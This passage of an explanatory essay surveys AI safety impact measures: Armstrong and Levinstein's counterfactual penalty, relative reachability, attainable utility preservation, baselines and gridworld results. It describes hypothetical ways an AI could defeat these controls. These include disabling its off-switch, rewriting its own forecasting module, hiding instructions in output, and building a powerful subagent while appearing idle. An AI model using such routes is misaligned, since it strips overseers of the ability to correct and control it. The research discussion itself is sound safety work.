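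R = max |P(V|X, O) − P(V|not-X, O)|

The saved planet appears on both sides and cancels out. Anything else the AI does, such as leaving its room to optimise the universe, appears only on the X side and incurs the penalty.

For the second forecast to make sense, the message has to be possible when the AI is off. Armstrong proposed connecting the output wire to a noisy gas that would type out random characters. Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that anyone who saw a coherent message would conclude that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had switched the AI on. Armstrong therefore specified that in the not-X world the gas produces the message. A commenter still worried about how improbable this was. A one-kilobyte message has 8,192 bits, so the gas would produce it with a probability of about 1 in 10^2466. An AI that had to assume this might find it more plausible that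 aliens had tampered with the gas or that it was in a simulation, and then it might not care about damaging the world outside. The commenter suggested asking for one bit at a time.

The larger problem is the message, because an AI could use the coordinates to break up the comet so that a piece hits a city, or hide extra instructions in the signal to the laser. Armstrong acknowledged that it could even take over through the channel "in the traditional way". He claimed only that the channel would be the one unsafe part of the system. When a commenter asked how this improved on locking the AI in a box with one wire coming out, he said that for the moment there was little difference. The penalty does have one advantage, since it also covers leaks that the builders of a physical box might overlook, such as sound or radio waves.

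Armstrong and Levinstein's second method exempts a result from the penalty, rather than a message. Suppose the AI gives stock market advice, and its owners will announce a year later that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold. The penalty compares the world in which they make this announcement after the AI advised them with the world in which they make it after random advice happened to work. The AI can therefore make them rich without penalty, as long as the rest of the world looks as it would if they had been lucky.

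If there are a thousand stocks and the owners announce success (A) when the recommended one beats all the others, a random choice succeeds with probability 1/1000. The AI can raise this almost to 1 without a penalty, so Armstrong and Levinstein call it a "probability pump". They warn that making A the AI's goal would be very dangerous, because an AI could produce the announcement by force. Using A for the comparison is safer, because people in the not-X world make the announcement only when they have succeeded, and a forced announcement would lead to a different future from a genuine one.

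This works only for things people could plausibly achieve by luck. Random advice could pick the best stock, but it would almost never contain the design of a new cancer drug. Taken literally, the formula also ignores worlds in which nobody makes the announcement. If an AI took over in 99.9% of cases, prevented the announcement in all of them, and behaved perfectly in the remaining 0.1%, the comparison would show no impact. The designers could close this gap by adding a second penalty for worlds without the announcement, but the AI would then have to keep those worlds close to the ones in which random advice failed.

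The third method splits the work between two AIs, Alice and Bob. To hit an approaching asteroid, the laser needs an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. Alice is designed to consider only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser has no correct y-coordinate and will miss, so giving the correct x-coordinate has almost no impact. Bob does the same for y. Both are almost certainly on, so the laser receives both coordinates and destroys the asteroid. A reader of Armstrong's extended this method to yes-or-no questions. Given an important question, one AI answers a second question that is hard but unimportant, and the other reports whether the two questions have different answers. Each report looks like a coin toss on its own, but together they give the answer to the important question.

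The method depends on the AIs not meeting. If Alice and Bob are robots and Alice sees Bob working, she has to believe he is off while watching him move. She will need some elaborate explanation, and Armstrong and Levinstein say her behaviour is then likely to become undefined. A commenter on *Link paper on reduced impact ideas*, the LessWrong post that announced their paper, objected that if the AI has to work out the physics for itself, even a "correct" x-coordinate could influence the world by a route nobody intended. The commenter added that if people already have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, they could give the problem to a safe AI that only does mathematics.

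Armstrong and Levinstein considered having Alice learn general rules, such as "don't take over the world", while Bob is off and then apply them when he is on. But the rule "do nothing if Bob is off, and start a nuclear war if he is on" fits the case where Bob is off equally well. This rule looks artificial, but they know of no easy way to exclude such rules. They compare this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a made-up colour that applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, and it is hard to say formally why people should expect the next one to be green.

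### Two faults in the penalty itself

Armstrong and Levinstein admit that R isn't a utility function. A utility function assigns values to worlds, while R depends on probabilities that the AI calculates with its own forecasting module. If the AI can modify itself, it can change the module. A commenter on the 2013 post described the extreme case, in which the AI sets every probability to zero. The two forecasts then don't differ, so the AI can optimise the universe without a penalty.

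Armstrong and Levinstein don't find it fully reassuring to argue that an AI that cares about low impact would make sure its future versions care about it too. They cite AI researcher Steve Omohundro's view that an agent with any goal other than a utility function will try to change that goal if it can. In 2013, Armstrong had suggested defining R by the exact code of the original module, so that altering the running copy would make no difference. This turns the objective into a proper utility function, but the definition has to cover everything that affects the forecast. If it leaves out the software that prepares the module's data, for example, the AI could alter that software instead.

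Keeping the module fixed also weakens one of Armstrong's best arguments. He claimed that an AI can't hide a takeover from the penalty, because it can't plan a takeover it can't foresee. This holds only while the same module makes the plans and calculates the penalty. If the AI improves its planning but the penalty still uses the original module, the AI may find plans with effects that it can predict but the original module can't, and the penalty would not count those effects.

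Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, but they call this a patch and note that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, whether or not it is safe. Indifference may not be enough, because Alice and Bob each have almost no impact when the other is off but together destroy an asteroid. Assuming that the others are on can also fail. If Bob would take over the world whenever Alice didn't, Alice can do it herself and count her impact as zero. To catch both problems, a penalty would have to consider every combination of the other AIs being on or off, and for thirty other AIs there are more than a billion combinations.

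## Later measures: what the agent can still reach or achieve

Armstrong's measures compare how the world turns out with and without the AI. After 2017, researchers began to measure what the agent could still do. Someone who breaks a vase can no longer reach any future in which it is whole, and someone who steals a password gains new abilities even without using it. The two main measures of this kind are relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, and attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a year later.

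Both belong to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Their inventors first tested them in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. One of the agent's actions is a no-op, which means doing nothing for a turn. The world without the AI can then be defined as the world in which the agent keeps choosing the no-op, so the noisy wire is unnecessary. Krakovna admitted on AXRP that doing nothing has no such clear definition in the real world.

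### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* defines the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over everything the agent could do. If γ is 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.729. If γ is 1, only whether the agent can get there matters.

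One could penalise the agent for making the baseline state hard to reach. But this penalty hits its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state x in the environment:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and |S| is the number of states.

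For example, suppose a room has two rows of three squares, with a vase in the middle of the top row. The agent starts at the top left and wants to reach the top right. It can stand on five squares while the vase is whole and on all six once the vase is broken, which makes 11 states. With γ at 1, an agent that does nothing can still reach all 11. An agent that walks through the vase can then reach only six, so d is 5/11, or about 0.45. Walking around the vase keeps d at zero but takes four moves instead of two. If each move lowers the reward by 0.1 and the penalty counts once, the agent takes the detour when the penalty weight is above 0.44.

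The measure distinguishes one broken vase from two, but barely distinguishes a large number from a larger one. If the room has many vases that the agent can break independently, breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach, breaking the second another quarter, and so on. Ten broken vases score 0.999, and a hundred score hardly more. Armstrong's measures had the same problem with long lists of variables.

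### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the fact that designers make mistakes in the reward function and then correct them. A correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the correct goal required. Nobody can write that goal down in advance, but an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many other goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

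The designers therefore supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a now and then devoted itself to goal i. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)| / Σ Q_i(s, no-op)

Dividing by the second sum turns the penalty into a share of what the agent could have achieved by waiting, which gives the penalty weight λ a clear meaning. In the gridworld tests, reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The net reward was 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished. As Barnett describes in *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), Turner tentatively suggested another unit, the impact of running a small device that makes one paperclip.

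Armstrong and Levinstein's measure over a set of utility functions looks much like AUP's:

| Measure | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|
| AUP | Σ \|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)\| |
| Armstrong and Levinstein | max \|E(u′\|A, X) − E(u′\|A, not-X)\| |

Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty and AUP both use a collection of goals that need not include the correct one in any recognisable form. E is how well a goal will fare given what the AI is going to do, while Q is how well it would fare if the AI dropped its task and pursued that goal. Suppose an AI obtains the passwords to a bank and will never use them. The expected balance of every account stays the same, so Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty is close to zero. But the AI could now bring about very different balances, and AUP penalises that. Now suppose an AI paints every building green but could quickly restore the old colours. This greatly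 changes the expected value of a utility function about colour, but AUP barely penalises it.

The later papers acknowledge only some of these connections to earlier work. Krakovna and colleagues cite Armstrong and Levinstein for defining inaction as never deploying the agent. Krakovna also said on the AXRP podcast that she thought Armstrong and Levinstein's paper was the first to compare an AI with an inaction counterfactual. Turner and colleagues describe that paper as an attempt to minimise change to "state features", which fits its long list of variables but not its set of utility functions. They call such approaches more indirect than their own and count relative reachability as a special case of AUP.

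### Choosing the baseline

The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can't reach any state that contains it. An agent with this baseline therefore has a reason to take the dish away, which they call interference.

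If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acts, the person eats the sushi there too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. This baseline derives from Armstrong's, and it brings back offsetting. In another gridworld, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so after the rescue the agent receives a penalty on every turn that the vase stays whole. If the penalty is 1 per turn and 15 turns remain, leaving the vase alone brings a total penalty of 15, while putting it back so that it breaks three turns later brings a penalty of about 3. The agent already has its reward, so it puts the vase back.

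To prevent offsetting, Turner and colleagues used the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing on that one turn. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase whole, so the agent has nothing to offset. The agent receives a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change.

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole on the next turn, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Both groups therefore simulate the agent standing still for a while after acting, and compare the result with a simulation in which it stands still from the start of that turn.

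A simulation doesn't give the agent a reason to clean up. Krakovna gave AXRP the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, the default becomes an open door and whatever the wind or burglars do, so the agent incurs a penalty for closing it. The never-acting baseline doesn't penalize closing the door, because the door is shut in that world. Krakovna at first thought the stepwise baseline was clearly better, but by 2021 she no longer did. She suggested that the reward function should handle the vase by rewarding the agent for every turn the vase is whole, instead of once for the rescue. That works for a vase, but her interviewer pointed out that it is hard to list every good consequence of a cure for cancer.

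Neither baseline works well over a long period. The never-acting world drifts further from the real one the longer the agent runs. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is not penalized for any harm that doing nothing would also cause. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the agent can spill it without a penalty.

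### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Krakovna and colleagues tested each combination of baseline and measure on 20 random seeds, scoring the unwanted behaviour 0 and the best behaviour 1. In the sushi world, both relative reachability and their version of AUP scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and nearly 1 with the other two baselines. In the vase world, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the never-acting baseline, and every measure did well with the stepwise baseline. In a third world, the agent could push a box to the side or into a corner, where it would stay stuck. The penalty for being unable to return to the baseline scored 0 in this world, while relative reachability and AUP scored close to 1.

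For each penalty, the experimenters tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. This shows that a good weight exists in these worlds, but a designer who could compute that measure for a real task would have little need for an impact penalty.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, where the agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. AUP used 30 random auxiliary functions, and each variant changed one design choice.

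| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acting baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without simulation | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
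| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The off-switch column shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off can keep its abilities by disabling the switch. Compared with doing nothing, this is a gain, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it.

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains, so the table isn't good evidence that attainable utility beats reachability. More surprisingly, they found that as few as five random goals were enough to protect the crate. They took this as a sign that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with the ability to achieve others.

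In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved to SafeLife, a video game version of Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, and a level can have billions of states. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the reward does not discourage it from destroying nearby green patterns. The side-effect score measures how far the final arrangement of green cells is from the one the game would have produced without the agent. The score therefore uses Armstrong's comparison to evaluate the penalty, although the penalty itself uses a different baseline.

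The AUP agent had one auxiliary goal. It wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. It then spent a million steps learning to maximise this reward and the remaining 3.9 million learning the task under the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. On one of the harder tasks, the agents trained for longer. The comparison below is with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

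| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy | 28% | higher |
| Remove cells, easy | about 75% | similar |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells near random spawners | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for a goal that wasn't deliberately connected to green cells, though a separate set of runs on the easiest task left just over half the side effects. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state reduced side effects more than AUP did on two of the three tasks without spawners and about as much on the third, but its agent earned less reward. With random spawners, where the board changes by itself, that agent usually earned nothing. Some of AUP's behaviour remains unexplained. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of the gridworld result. As the final λ rose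 beyond 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

### Building a second agent

All these tests involved an agent acting alone. In *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (Armstrong, 2020), Armstrong called attainable utility more promising than his own earlier measures, which had needed tricks to get any useful work done. He then described how an agent could evade it.

A robot, A, lives in a long corridor and earns reward when any robot presses a blue button at the far end. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that steps into one can go anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designers give A the auxiliary goal of standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach. With a discount of 0.9, this goal is worth 0.9³, or 0.729, when A is two moves from a teleporter, and 0.81 when it is one move away. In this setup,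 a strong enough penalty on changes in this value keeps A out of the teleporters, because A zigzags down the corridor to stay two moves from the nearest one.

Now A finds parts for a second robot, a subagent. While A assembles it, A's own quickest way to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter, so the value stays at 0.729 and A incurs no penalty. Once the subagent is running, A does nothing forever, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline. The subagent walks into a teleporter, gains the power the penalty was supposed to prevent, and presses the blue button.

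Changing the baseline doesn't reliably help. If A's abilities still count after it stops moving, the subagent can arrange for them to stay the same. For instance, it can promise to take A to the red button after a suitable delay if A asks, which A never does. If the penalty covers only gains in ability, the subagent can take A apart.

Turner replied that this was probably the main open problem in impact measurement, but thought it should be possible to formalise an agent's own power in a way that withstood such tricks. Another commenter doubted that the subagent would be so free, because building a machine that will later weaken A should carry a large penalty. Armstrong answered that the subagent only has to help or hinder A just enough to keep the measured value constant. Such a subagent must be built carefully, and a weak agent might not manage it, but an impact penalty is meant to restrain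 agents that could.

Armstrong also explained the general problem. The penalty is meant to keep constant what A could achieve if it tried. Once there is a subagent, the penalty either requires A to keep constant what will actually happen to the auxiliary goals, or requires nothing. In the first case, AUP reverts to something like the expected-value measure of 2015. Including the subagent's abilities in the penalty would fix this, but designers would need a way to tell a subagent from a person. Otherwise, the AI would have a reason to stop people from becoming more capable.

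### Whether impact depends on human values

Armstrong argued that limiting impact still requires describing what people value, although relative reachability and random auxiliary goals had seemed to fulfil his original hope of avoiding this. In *Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019), a robot can save time by running through a shallow pool and kicking a bucket of water into it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different mix of salts from the pool. The physical event is the same in every case, but whether the robot can reverse it depends on what people care about. Refilling the bucket is enough if they only want a bucketful of water. Reversal is difficult if the water had a precise salt balance for an industrial process, and impossible if it was the last bathwater of somebody's late husband.

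Turner objected that the robot could walk around the bucket, and that AUP was never meant to work out which objects people care about. He wrote in a comment on Barnett's post that its purpose is to produce an agent that achieves its goal "without acting to gain or lose power". If people keep control, they can correct smaller mistakes. Armstrong replied that almost every action is irreversible by some standard, so an AI that avoids every such action can't do anything. He argued that the AI sometimes has to take one, such as kicking the bucket, and that only human preferences determine when.

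Rohin Shah stated the difficulty more generally. According to Barnett, he thought it hard for an impact measure to be objective (not dependent on human values), safe (preventing every catastrophic plan) and useful (still allowing the AI to do something worthwhile) all at once. Shah doubted that an AUP agent could do anything useful. Turner thought the three requirements were about right.

Krakovna replied to Armstrong with two suggestions that give up some objectivity. The first was to lower the penalty weight when the task matters more than the bucket, for example when there is a fire on the other side of the pool. But lowering a single weight reduces the penalty for kicking any bucket, including the one with the bathwater. Her second suggestion deals with this by giving some states or auxiliary goals more weight than others, using preferences that the AI infers from how people have already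 arranged the world. She argued that an impact measure is still worthwhile if it needs less information about preferences than learning them all would. Armstrong agreed completely, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

This seems the right conclusion. It also partly defends Turner, because losing control to an AI is bad on almost anyone's values, while people differ on how much a bucket matters. On AXRP, Krakovna added that an explicit low-impact term might make an AI's reward function easier for people to interpret. She expected any good future measure to include the agent's available options in some form, but she was much less sure that anyone would find a good baseline.

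### Work since 2023

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still called a formal definition of low impact elusive. More recent work has used parts of the approach for other purposes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, generalise AUP's penalty to other scoring functions and use feedback to adjust the penalty's weight. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses a baseline to judge how badly an agent has performed, rather than to limit what the agent changes. It also discusses Kosoy's proposal to use as the baseline an agent that always hands the decision to a human, which avoids the crash on the winding road if the human can drive.

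The problem of the idle AI has also reappeared. *RLVP* (2026) describes a training method that rewards an agent for the outcome and penalises specific, checkable violations along the way, rather than impact in general. When the researchers trained on the penalty alone, without the outcome reward, task success fell to zero on every random seed because the agent learned to avoid penalties by doing nothing useful. They recommend penalising only what the agent does, never what it fails to do, and pairing each penalty with a reward for complying. Turner and colleagues had seen a milder form of the problem in SafeLife, where they kept the outcome reward. They raised λ gradually because an agent that faces a heavy penalty before it has time to adapt settles on inaction.
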